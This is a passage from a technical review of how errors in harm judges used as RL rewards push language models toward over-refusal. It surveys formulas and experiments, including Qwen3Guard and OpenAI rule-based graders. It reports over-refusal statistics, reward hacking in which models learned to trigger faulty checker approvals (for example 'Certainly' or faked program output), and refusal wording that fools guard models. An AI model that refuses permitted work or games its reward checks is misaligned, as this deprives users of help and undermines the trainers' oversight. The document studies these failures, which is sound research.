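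A good overall J isn't enough, because the condition has to hold on every request. Suppose the judge flags 60% of harmless answers about medication and misses 50% of harmful answers about fraud. The bonus has to be above 0.6 for medication and below 0.5 for fraud, so no single value works for both, even if the judge is nearly perfect on everything else.

A team could escape the trade-off by giving the bonus only on requests that someone has labelled harmless, but this would depend on accurate labels. If a harmful request were labelled harmless, the model would get the bonus for a harmful answer. Labelling a harmless request as harmful would remove its protection against false alarms.

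### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

Some rewards multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score instead of adding a bonus, as in the version that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe at OpenAI. In the simplest case, the safety score is 1 or 0 and the helpfulness score doesn't depend on the safety verdict. Call the helpfulness of an answer h_A and that of a refusal h_R. A harmless answer then has an expected reward of (1 − f) × h_A, and a refusal earns h_R. The policy tips toward refusal when

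f > 1 − h_R/h_A

With a refusal worth 0.3 and an answer worth 0.9, the tipping point is 67%. If the helpfulness grader gives more credit for a courteous refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives, and the refusal is worth 0.6, the tipping point falls to 33%. Rewarding good refusals more thus makes the policy switch to them sooner. The difference shows in the refusal rates for the policy that starts at 2%, with β at 0.05:

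| False-alarm rate | Refusal worth 0.3 | Refusal worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.001% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 29% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 71% |

The tipping point also depends on how well the policy answers. On a difficult question where its answers are worth only 0.5, a refusal worth 0.3 scores higher on average than answering once the false-alarm rate passes 40%. A refusal worth 0.6 scores higher even with no false alarms. An additive bonus for any attempt avoids this weakness, but it also rewards poor answers.

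On harmful requests, the policy learns to refuse as long as the miss rate is below h_R/h_A. That limit is 33% when refusals score 0.3 and 67% when they score 0.6, so the tolerances for misses and false alarms again add up to 100%, provided the grader scores refusals the same way on both kinds of request. They add up to more if the grader scores refusals lower on harmless requests than on harmful ones. For example, if refusing scores 0.1 on a harmless request and 0.6 on a harmful one, with answers still at 0.9, the policy withstands false-alarm rates of up to 89% and miss rates of up to 67%. But this requires a grader that can distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. If a word such as "kill" leads both the grader and the harm judge to mistake harmless requests for harmful ones, refusals will score 0.6 on the same requests that cause false alarms.

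### Two judges with the same average error

So far, f has been the false-alarm rate on one request, but tests of a judge usually report an average over many requests. In one example, two judges both wrongly flag 5% of harmless answers on average, the additive bonus is 0.3, the starting refusal rate is 2%, and β is 0.05.

One judge errs at random, flagging 5% of the answers to every request. Since this rate is far below the bonus of 0.3, training lowers the refusal rate on every request to about one in 7,000. The other judge flags every answer to 5% of the requests and no answers to the rest. On the affected requests, the flag rate exceeds the bonus by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the policy learns to refuse them more than 99.9% of the time. Overall, it refuses 5% of harmless requests, more than 300 times the rate with the random judge.

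A judge that flags half the answers to a tenth of the requests also has an average false-alarm rate of 5%, and the policy refuses 53% of those requests, or 5.3% of the total. This is worse than when the judge's errors are certain. With an average of 5%, at most a sixth of the requests (0.05/0.3) can have a false-alarm rate of 30% or more. The average therefore limits the share of requests that training can push toward refusal, but that share can be anywhere from zero to a sixth.

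Telling the two judges apart requires several answers per request, because with only one, each judge would flag about one answer in twenty. If each request has eight answers, the random judge will almost never flag all eight, while the other judge will do so on 5% of the requests. The intraclass correlation measures this clustering, and is 0 for the random judge and 1 for the judge whose errors depend entirely on the request. Gupta and Joshi cite a value of 0.53 for the failures of an answer checker across eight answers to the same problem, but note that the difficulty of the problems may explain part of it. Harm-judging errors may cluster even more strongly when a word in the request triggers them. A test therefore needs many requests and several answers to at least some of them, even though the repeated answers add little to the precision of the average error rate.

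### When the algorithm rescales the rewards

The formula assumes that the algorithm uses the rewards as they are. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm behind most open reasoning models, divides them by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Vojnovic and Yun found that, for a question with two possible answers, this division acts like multiplying β by the standard deviation. For a pass/fail reward the standard deviation is never above 0.5, so the penalty is at most half as strong as it would be without the division, and it weakens further as the rewards in a group become more alike. They also found that GRPO's own penalty affects the policy differently from the KL penalty in the formula.

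Putting the safety-only reward into their equations, with refusals starting at 2% and β at 0.05, gives these refusal rates:

| False-alarm rate | Log-odds formula | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 95% |
| 20% | 53% | 76% | 99% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 90% | 99.5% |

The first row has the most serious consequences. In a large group with 5% false alarms, nearly every reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the penalty has roughly a fifth of its nominal strength. As refusals spread, flagged answers become rarer, the standard deviation falls and the penalty weakens further. A false-alarm rate that looked tolerable under the simple formula is then enough to make the policy refuse almost always. Results for groups of eight or sixteen answers should fall between the last two columns.

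Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same kind of amplification with the ordinary KL penalty and a fixed verdict for each answer. Over repeated rounds, the share of outputs that pass always settles above its level in the starting model. With a harm judge, the outputs that pass include refusals.

Rescaling can also change the effect of a bonus. In groups of two, only which output scored higher matters. With a bonus of 0.3, an answer that passes earns 1.3 and beats a refusal, while an answer that fails earns 0.3 and loses to it. This order is the same for any bonus between 0 and 1, so the tipping point stays at 50%. In very large groups, the tipping point again equals the size of the bonus. A team that changes the group size should therefore recheck its bonus.

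Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. According to Vojnovic and Yun, removing the division and switching to the ordinary KL penalty restores a solution like the log-odds formula, except that the reward gap is multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers in a group.

### What the two-option model leaves out

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran long enough. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under idealized learning dynamics, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. Without a KL penalty, the two-option policy therefore keeps moving toward whichever option earns more reward, and only the length of the run limits how far it gets. With a penalty, it approaches the value in the formula and slows down as it gets closer. If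 the safety-only example stops when the log-odds have covered half the distance to that value, a false-alarm rate of 20% gives 13% refusals instead of 53%, and a rate of 50% gives 75% instead of 99.8%. A short pilot run can therefore greatly underestimate how often the model will refuse after a full run with the same judge.

Sampling slows the early stages further, because training can only reward a refusal that the policy produces. At a refusal rate of 2%, about 15% of groups of eight responses contain a refusal, and at 0.1% fewer than 1% do. Refusals may hardly increase for a long time and then increase quickly once they appear in most groups.

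A judge often gives the same verdict each time it reads the same text, so the policy can learn which of the many possible answers pass. The two-option model leaves this out because it treats false alarms as chance events that no answer can avoid. Dymetman calculates that when the verdict for each text is fixed, the ideal policy approaches what he calls the *filtered model* as β becomes small. This is the starting model with every failing output removed and the rest kept in their original proportions.

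Suppose the judge always flags a certain 20% of the answers to a harmless request and always passes the others. The starting model refuses 2% of the time, gives a passing answer 78.4% of the time and gives a failing answer 19.6% of the time. Once training removes the failing answers, refusals make up 2/80.4, or 2.5%, of the output. The two-option model predicted 53% for the same false-alarm rate. Even if the judge flagged 90% of the answers, refusals would rise only to 17%, and they would reach 100% only if it flagged every answer.

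Switching to answers that the judge doesn't flag makes the policy less useful if the flagged answers are the useful ones. If a judge flagged every answer containing the command for stopping a process, the trained policy would discuss processes in general terms and never give the command. A count of refusals would not show this loss, because the policy still answers.

Dymetman also doubts that real language models can reach the filtered model. They would have to redistribute probability over all the passing answers in the right proportions, whereas concentrating it on a few passing texts is easy. He expects a low β to push training toward those few texts. A stock refusal is a likely candidate to be one of them, because it is short, nearly identical across requests and almost certain to pass. The actual refusal rate could then be well above 2.5%.

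The formula treats each request separately, but the same parameters produce every answer, so training on one request can change the answers to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on toxic requests paired with refusals also rejected more than 20% of requests that only seemed toxic. The training used example refusals and no harm judge, so false alarms in a reward can't explain the result. The paper's explanation is that when a model represents two requests in similar ways, learning to refuse one raises the probability of refusing the other.

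Similarity between requests can also dilute a judge's errors. The judge described earlier flags every answer to 5% of the requests. If the policy can't distinguish each of these from one harmless lookalike on which the judge never errs, it faces a false-alarm rate of 50% on a tenth of all requests. It then refuses 5.3% of harmless requests overall, including some whose answers the judge had always passed. With four lookalikes instead of one, the rate is 20% on a quarter of all requests, which is below the bonus of 0.3, so refusals nearly disappear. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training set could therefore cancel a false alarm that the team has not found, as long as the judge gets most of the lookalikes right.

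## Random and systematic errors in controlled training experiments

An experimenter could test the calculations above directly by corrupting a known share of a set of correct verdicts on harm, training a policy on the result and counting its refusals. A non-exhaustive literature search in late 2026 found no experiment that adds false alarms at known rates in this way. Researchers have run many such experiments in mathematics and programming, where an answer key or unit tests supply nearly perfect verdicts to corrupt. Those experiments are evidence about refusals only by analogy. They also cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

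Below, a *wrong rejection* denies the reward to a correct answer, as a false alarm does to a harmless answer. A *wrong approval* gives the reward to an incorrect answer, as a miss does to a harmful answer.

### How random errors scale the learning signal

Suppose a checker's errors are random, so they depend only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 minus the wrong-rejection rate, and an incorrect answer earns the wrong-approval rate. The difference between the two is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect checker, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. *Rate or Fate?* works out the consequences for GRPO without a KL penalty. If p is the probability of an incorrect answer, then in the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of incorrect answer, each step changes p in proportion to

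−(J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, incorrect answers become rarer, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. When J is zero, training has no direction. When J is negative, incorrect answers take over.

For a harm judge, "incorrect" means harmful. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a guard with a false-alarm rate of 9.05% and a miss rate of 3.30% on WildJailbreak, a public test set. Its J is

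1 − 0.0905 − 0.0330 = 0.877

If the guard made random errors at these rates on a policy's answers, a policy that gave harmful answers half the time would learn at about 88% of the speed it would with a perfect judge. When only 5% of its answers were harmful, it would learn at 56% of that speed. The speed would fall because GRPO divides by the variation in rewards, and by then most of that variation would come from false alarms on harmless answers.

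*Rate or Fate?* tested the three cases on about 10,000 Python problems. The researchers flipped the unit-test verdicts at random and trained a small Qwen model for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong approvals (misses) | Wrong rejections (false alarms) | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
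| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the formula predicted. The theory also predicts that any run with a positive J will eventually match the clean run, but the experiment was too short to show this. The near-total loss at J = −0.1 may also be partly due to the training software, which gave no reward to answers that ran past the length limit. This could have lowered the effective J as the model got worse.

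With a KL penalty, where the policy settles depends on J, so longer training does not necessarily make up for the errors. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training. Random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may have come from leaving out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy.

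The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that wrong approvals do more damage than wrong rejections, and Gupta and Joshi repeat this as a general finding. The formula suggests that which error does more damage depends on how good the policy already is. The Python model was wrong 87% of the time at the start, so wrong approvals affected most of its answers. At that accuracy, the formula predicts that learning is 2.3 times faster with 70% wrong rejections than with 70% wrong approvals. For a policy whose answers are already 95% harmless, it predicts that learning is 3.7 times faster with 70% wrong approvals than with 70% wrong rejections. A team training a chat model that is already fairly safe therefore shouldn't assume that random wrong approvals are the more damaging error.

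### How much random error training tolerates

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate random reward errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 57,000 mathematics problems. They flipped the rewards for a random share of the questions, giving 0 to every correct answer and 1 to every incorrect one. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2). Training failed when they flipped rewards for 50% of the questions, where J is zero.

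These are peak scores from runs without a KL penalty, and other models tolerated fewer flips. In the same study, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, even though J was still 0.4.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) explain in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* why flipping all the rewards for a question is also a mild form of noise. If every reward in a group of answers flips, every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. With a flip probability of q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the clean one, so it keeps the correct sign whenever q is below 50%. Flipping the rewards for individual answers changes how the answers rank within the group. Lv and colleagues had argued that individual flips hardly count as noise because they only make rewards sparser.

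Plesner and colleagues tested both whole-group flips and flips of individual answers on short Python problems. At a noise rate of 10%, their Qwen model reached a best score of 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with individual flips, against 0.900 with clean rewards. The 0.864 figure comes from two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. With whole-group flips, the average loss stayed below 1 point at noise rates up to 20% and was about 2 points at 30%. However, the 95% interval at 20% extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

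A harm judge that errs independently on each answer resembles the individual flips, so the 40% result is a poor guide to how high its error rate can be before training suffers. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the policy saw a problem. A judge with a blind spot makes the same mistake every time, and they say their experiments don't model this.

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues gives a further reason to doubt that the tolerance carries over. They rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking the answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before the model began reasoning at such length that it ran out of space. They concluded that rewarding incorrect answers by mistake does little harm because those answers often contain useful reasoning. A wrongly rewarded refusal contains no such partial progress toward an answer.

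Some of the tolerance may also come from memorized test questions. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen mathematics model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a high score on that test is weak evidence of the reward's quality.

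Experiments with real model judges give a less comfortable picture:

- Lv and colleagues trained policies on open-ended questions with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. In head-to-head comparisons, the policy from the 85% model had a net advantage of 4 percentage points over the one from the 75% model, and 25 points over the one from the 65% model.
- Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted their results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's own scores kept rising. They ran each judge only once.
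- Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it.

These judges differ in more than their error rates, so the figures don't set a minimum accuracy for a harm judge.

### Answer keys that are wrong on particular questions

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that random flips are a poor model of real errors. Practical checkers usually follow fixed rules, so a wrong entry in the answer key gives the wrong verdict every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right in an earlier experiment that had seemed to show learning from entirely wrong keys.

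They removed those and trained a Qwen mathematics model on 12,769 problems whose answer keys contained the model's own wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct keys. Across their benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Keys made of random numbers lowered accuracy further, to below its level before training.

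Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

The closest counterpart in safety training is a harmless request mislabeled "malicious", in the design where the label decides which behavior earns the reward. On that request, J is −1. A mathematics model with a wrong answer key earns the reward only if it produces the specific wrong number in the key, while a model trained on the mislabeled request can earn it with any clear refusal. The losses Zhu and Kang measured could therefore understate the effect on refusals.

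### Errors tied to a feature of the answer

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors in the same task. The task used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They added one faulty rule at a time to the checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with four answers per question, then tested them on 500 new questions. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo3-7B answered 16.2% correctly.

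| Planted error | Counterpart in a harm judge | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Perfect judge | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | Random false alarms | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Approves half of incorrect answers at random | Random misses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | False alarms tied to a format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves incorrect answers within 10% of the true value | Misses on mildly harmful answers | 69.2% | 54.3% |
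| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | Misses tied to an opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | Misses tied to a habit that makes answers worse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The formatting rule barely reduced performance because both models learned to write their answers another way.

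The wrong approvals did lasting damage because the models learned to write answers that triggered them. When the trigger was "Certainly", the Qwen model began its answers with the word and usually went on to reason correctly. Soon nearly every answer earned the full reward, so the advantages shrank to zero and learning stalled. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write what looked like a program and make up its output. The checker approved these answers, and the model lost the ability to do the sums.

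To explain the difference, the researchers defined a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage a perfect checker would give answers containing it. A negative value means those answers are worse than average. They trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the instructions endlessly, and only 2% of its final answers were correct. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The phrase disappeared during training, and the model reached 89% accuracy. "To the result" was common and had a positive conditional advantage, 0.27. That model's accuracy stopped improving at 68%.

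The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the checker approved near misses on only one side of the true value, it made fewer wrong approvals at the start than when it approved them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. How reliably the trigger worked mattered more. When "python" earned a wrong approval only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't exploit it at all. A harm judge with a low average miss rate can therefore still ruin a policy if it reliably passes one kind of bad answer that the policy can easily produce.

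Errors that researchers didn't plant can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues with a language-model judge that tended to approve generic openings. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against a pass/fail judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs. The damage is smaller when a policy can't learn to trigger an error. One set of incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.20.

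Harm judges have similar weaknesses. Feng and colleagues found that starting a harmful answer with refusal wording could change the verdict to harmless in all seven guard models they tested.

### When every English answer fails

The formatting rule left the models an easy alternative. Egashira and colleagues also tried a much harsher rule that rejected every correct answer written in English, which at the start meant almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to do the sums in Chinese and, after a long delay, went on improving. OLMo kept using English but inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to make mistakes.

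The equivalent for a harm judge would be a false alarm caused by an answer's wording, which the policy can learn to avoid by rephrasing its answers. The number of false alarms at the start of training can therefore be much higher than the number that remain at the end.

When the judge reacts to the request, the policy can't avoid the error by rewording its answer. For example, a judge might flag every answer about medication doses. The equivalent in math is a checker that rejects every answer in one domain, such as geometry. Egashira and colleagues argue that training on that domain can do no more than plateau, since the model gets no useful signal there. Gupta and Joshi list this among the survey's findings, but the original paper offers only a single sentence of reasoning for it and no experiment.

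### How far the analogy holds for a flagged topic

The reasoning about geometry is sound for mathematics, because a group in which every answer earns 0 doesn't change the policy. The same is true of the medication judge when all eight outputs in a group are answers. But if one of the eight is a refusal and earns 1, the group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The refusal then has an advantage of +2.65 and each answer has an advantage of −0.38, which pushes the policy strongly toward refusing.

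The analogy therefore holds only while the policy never refuses on that topic, so it soon fails for a chat model that already refuses sometimes. By the earlier tipping-point calculation, a bonus for answering would prevent this only if it exceeded the entire safety reward.

A refusal on a harmless request works much like the "python" trigger. The judge always passes it, but a reward that measured both safety and usefulness would score it below a good answer, so its conditional advantage is negative. In the experiments with phrases, such triggers disappeared if they were rare, because correct answers also earned the reward and displaced them. On a topic that the judge always flags, correct answers earn nothing, so they would not displace even rare refusals.

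Egashira and colleagues ran one experiment close to this combination, in which the checker rejected correct answers in English and approved incorrect answers that contained "Certainly". Qwen again switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo had been able to learn under either rule alone, but it collapsed completely under both. With its correct English answers rejected, it found no way to earn the reward other than giving incorrect answers that contained "Certainly".

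Even this experiment differs from safety training in important ways. The faulty rules applied to every question, whereas a harm judge may wrongly flag one topic and judge similar ones correctly. That difference could either limit refusals or let them spread. The arithmetic models also initially got about four in five answers wrong, while a chat model may already answer most harmless requests well. These results are good reason to expect refusals on a flagged topic, but they are not enough to estimate the refusal rate.

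### The nearest experiments on safety

Three studies come closer to the missing experiment, though each lacks an essential part of it.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had a language model move through small grid worlds, receive a warning after each dangerous step, and rewrite its own safety rules between rounds. Gallego added false warnings to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the safe steps. At 50%, the average safety score across five worlds fell by 15%. Two worlds showed no loss at any rate, but in one that tested whether the model behaved the same without a supervisor, the score fell by 59% once the rate reached 20%. The experiment didn't involve refusals, and the model's parameters never changed. The model could also discount warnings that didn't recur, whereas a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning has no separate step for questioning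 its reward.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) introduced errors into safety data by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in datasets that included HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF. Reward models trained on this data lost little accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. This suggests that random labeling errors may partly average out before they reach a policy's reward. The experiment did not test errors that recur on one topic, and it measured the accuracy of reward models rather than how often a trained policy refuses.

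Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, measured refusals. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward. A language model recorded features of each request and answer, such as the topic and whether the user wanted a procedure, and fixed rules turned these features into preferences. The researchers trained the same policy on the same 465 pairs with two sets of labels. For one set, the language model judged each request once and reused that judgment for every answer to that request, while for the other, it judged the request again alongside each answer.

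With the shared judgments, the policy refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones. That was 2.99 percentage points less than with the other labels, averaged over five paired runs. The researchers detected no difference in refusals of toxic requests. Only the labels differed, so labeling decisions alone can change over-refusal. But the researchers did not introduce the errors deliberately and don't know how many false alarms each set of labels contained, so they can't calculate the effect per false alarm.

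## What happened when models were trained against harm judges

Several teams have trained language models with a harm judge in the reward and reported how often the models refused afterward. None of them deliberately set the judge's error rate, so their results don't separate the effect of the judge's errors from the effects of the rest of the training recipe. The rest of the reward can have a large effect. In two runs with the same judge, the model refused 97% of test requests under one reward formula and 5% under the other.

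### A guard's verdict as the whole reward

Those two runs come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small chat model that can either answer directly or reason first, and the harm judge was a guard of the same size, Qwen3Guard-4B. The guard-only run used the pass-or-fail reward described earlier, which is 1 if the guard finds both the reasoning and the final answer safe and 0 otherwise. A verdict of "controversial" counted as not safe. The hybrid run started from a helpfulness score, w, which came from a separate reward model called WorldPM, and capped it in two cases:

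| Guard's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| The reasoning or the answer is unsafe | the lower of −10 and w |
| The answer is a refusal | the lower of −5 and w |
| Neither | w |

All the training requests came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, which contains both plain harmful requests and disguised ones. The researchers sampled eight answers to each request and dropped any request whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since such a group provides no training signal. This left 6,700 samples for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with reasoning.

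To avoid testing the policy with the judge that had trained it, the team used two other models to grade safety, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard. WildGuard also counted the refusals. The results for direct answers were:

| Model | Refusals | Safe, per Qwen3-235B | Safe, per WildGuard | Win rate on general requests | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.9% | 47.5% | 64.7% | 9.5% | 19.1% |
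| Guard-only reward | 96.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 8.5% | 19.5% |
| Hybrid reward | 5.3% | 86.5% | 98.1% | 10.7% | 18.2% |

With reasoning switched on, the refusal rates were 6.5%, 95.2% and 6.2%.

The test set held 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, but the team published a single refusal rate for each model. If the rate covers the whole set, the guard-only model refused about

0.966 × 2,210 = 2,135 requests

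At most 2,000 of the refused requests were harmful, so the model refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones (64%). The same calculation for the reasoning mode gives a minimum of about 50%.

The 64% minimum depends on which requests the refusal rate covers, which the report does not state. The rate can't cover the 210 harmless requests alone if the model gave one answer per request, because 202 refusals would give 96.2% and 203 would give 96.7%, with nothing in between to give 96.6%. The hybrid model's 5.3% is impossible on that reading for the same reason. The rate could cover the 2,000 harmful requests alone, in which case it would not measure over-refusal. The whole set is the more natural reading, because the Qwen team describes both groups as its test set and treats the high rate as an over-refusal problem. Even on that reading, 64% is an inferred minimum rather than a measured rate.

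The guard-only model's refusals were concentrated on requests resembling the training data. Its mathematics score held steady and its win rate on general requests fell by only one point, so it cannot have refused most of those requests. A team that checked only general benchmarks would have missed nearly all of the damage.

The hybrid model's safety is harder to judge. Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% of its answers safe and WildGuard rated 98.1% safe, so the share of unsafe answers is 13.5% or 1.9%, depending on the grader. The two graders almost agreed on the guard-only model because flat refusals are easy to grade. The hybrid model refused few requests, although nine in ten of the test requests were harmful, so it must usually have responded to harmful requests in some other way, such as by changing the subject or giving a harmless version of what the user wanted. The graders disagreed about many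 of those responses.

That behavior follows from the reward. Since all the training requests were harmful, the refusal penalty fell on refusals that many content rules would require. The penalty also depended on how accurately the guard recognized refusals. On one public test, 83.3% of the answers that Qwen3Guard-4B classified as refusals were labeled as refusals in the test data, and about one in six were not. Such errors penalize a useful answer that merely contains some refusal wording.

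Another team might use the hybrid reward on harmless requests too, where the guard's false alarms would matter. Suppose a good answer earns w when it passes and −10 when the guard wrongly flags it, while a refusal earns −5. Refusing then pays better on average once the false-alarm rate exceeds

(w + 5) / (w + 10)

This limit is 50% for an answer with a helpfulness score of 0, 67% for a score of 5 and 29% for a score of −3. The formula therefore allows far more false alarms on questions the policy answers well than on questions it answers badly.

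### Judge error and the missing reward for answering

The guard-only result seems to have come mainly from a reward that did not require an answer, rather than from an overcautious guard. Even a perfect judge would have rewarded refusals in the same way. The training set was also supposed to contain no harmless requests, so the guard should have had no chance to raise false alarms on answers to them. Nothing in training gave the policy a reason to treat harmless requests differently.

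The guard's errors may have contributed, though. When it wrongly flagged a careful, harmless response to a harmful request, it made a flat refusal more rewarding by comparison. The filter could also have concentrated these errors. Suppose a few harmless requests had slipped into the harmful set and the guard did the filtering, which the report does not specify. A perfect guard would pass all eight answers to such a request, and the filter would drop it. A guard that flagged 5% of harmless answers at random would flag at least one of the eight 34% of the time, and the filter would then keep the request. The only harmless requests left in the set would therefore be ones on which the guard had made a mistake.

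Separating the effect of judge error from the effect of not rewarding answers would take four training runs on the same mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Two would use the guard's verdicts and two would use verdicts that people had corrected, and one run in each pair would add a reward for answering. The Qwen team varied only the reward formula and never trained with corrected verdicts.

Other experiments confirm that leaving out a reward can be enough to cause over-refusal. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) trains models to follow harmless instructions embedded in outside data and reject harmful ones. Its reward has separate parts, which the researchers removed one at a time while training Qwen3-4B. The model shifted toward over-refusal without the part for following harmless instructions and complied too often without the part for rejecting harmful ones, so neither part could make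 up for the loss of the other. Removing the judge's signal caused the largest loss of safety.

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a defense policy trained only on adversarial requests learned to start responses with a refusal even when the request was harmless. In the published example, this made Llama-3.1-70B decline a school arithmetic problem about children following an ice cream truck, which it could otherwise solve. The Qwen model could still do mathematics after training on similar data, so how far such refusals spread evidently depends on more than the absence of harmless requests. One example is also not enough to tell how often the arithmetic refusals occurred.

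Several teams now use different criteria to judge responses to malicious and harmless requests. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), the judge rewards refusals of malicious requests but scores helpfulness on harmless ones, explicitly to stop the policy from learning to refuse everything. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a separate judge for harmless requests, which scores over-refusal from 0 to 10. Both designs add a reward for answering harmless requests, but they depend on someone having sorted the requests correctly.

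### OpenAI's rule-based graders

A reward model trained on people's preferences can misjudge answers because of a gap in its data. Mu and colleagues encountered this problem at OpenAI in 2024. They asked annotators to collect four answers to each request and rate them from 1 to 7, then trained a reward model on the ratings. The first policy they trained with this model got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in their evaluation.

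They traced the failure to the mix of examples. Only about a third of the harmless requests came with a badly rated refusal, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. As a result, the reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers. This could have happened even if every individual rating was right. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, but the imbalance within it was enough to cause the failure. The researchers repaired the data by replacing one imperfect answer to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50, and used the resulting model as their human-data baseline.

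Their alternative added graded rules to a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each type of request had about 20 φ terms, each computed from the grader's probabilities for the yes-or-no questions described earlier. A program adjusted the weights w until the total reward ranked an ideal answer above flawed ones. These answers were synthetic. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

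Members of the team then compared answers from three large models without knowing which model had written each one. They labeled 283 of the requests as ones a model should answer and 70 as ones it should refuse.

| Training data or reward | Over-refusal | Answers with disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Human safety ratings | 15.3% | 0% |
| Rule-based reward | 3.0% | 2.7% |

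The human-data model even declined to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judges, because the two safety-trained models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning began, some written or chosen by annotators and some synthetic. The 0% result also comes from only 70 requests that called for a refusal, so the true failure rate could be slightly above zero.

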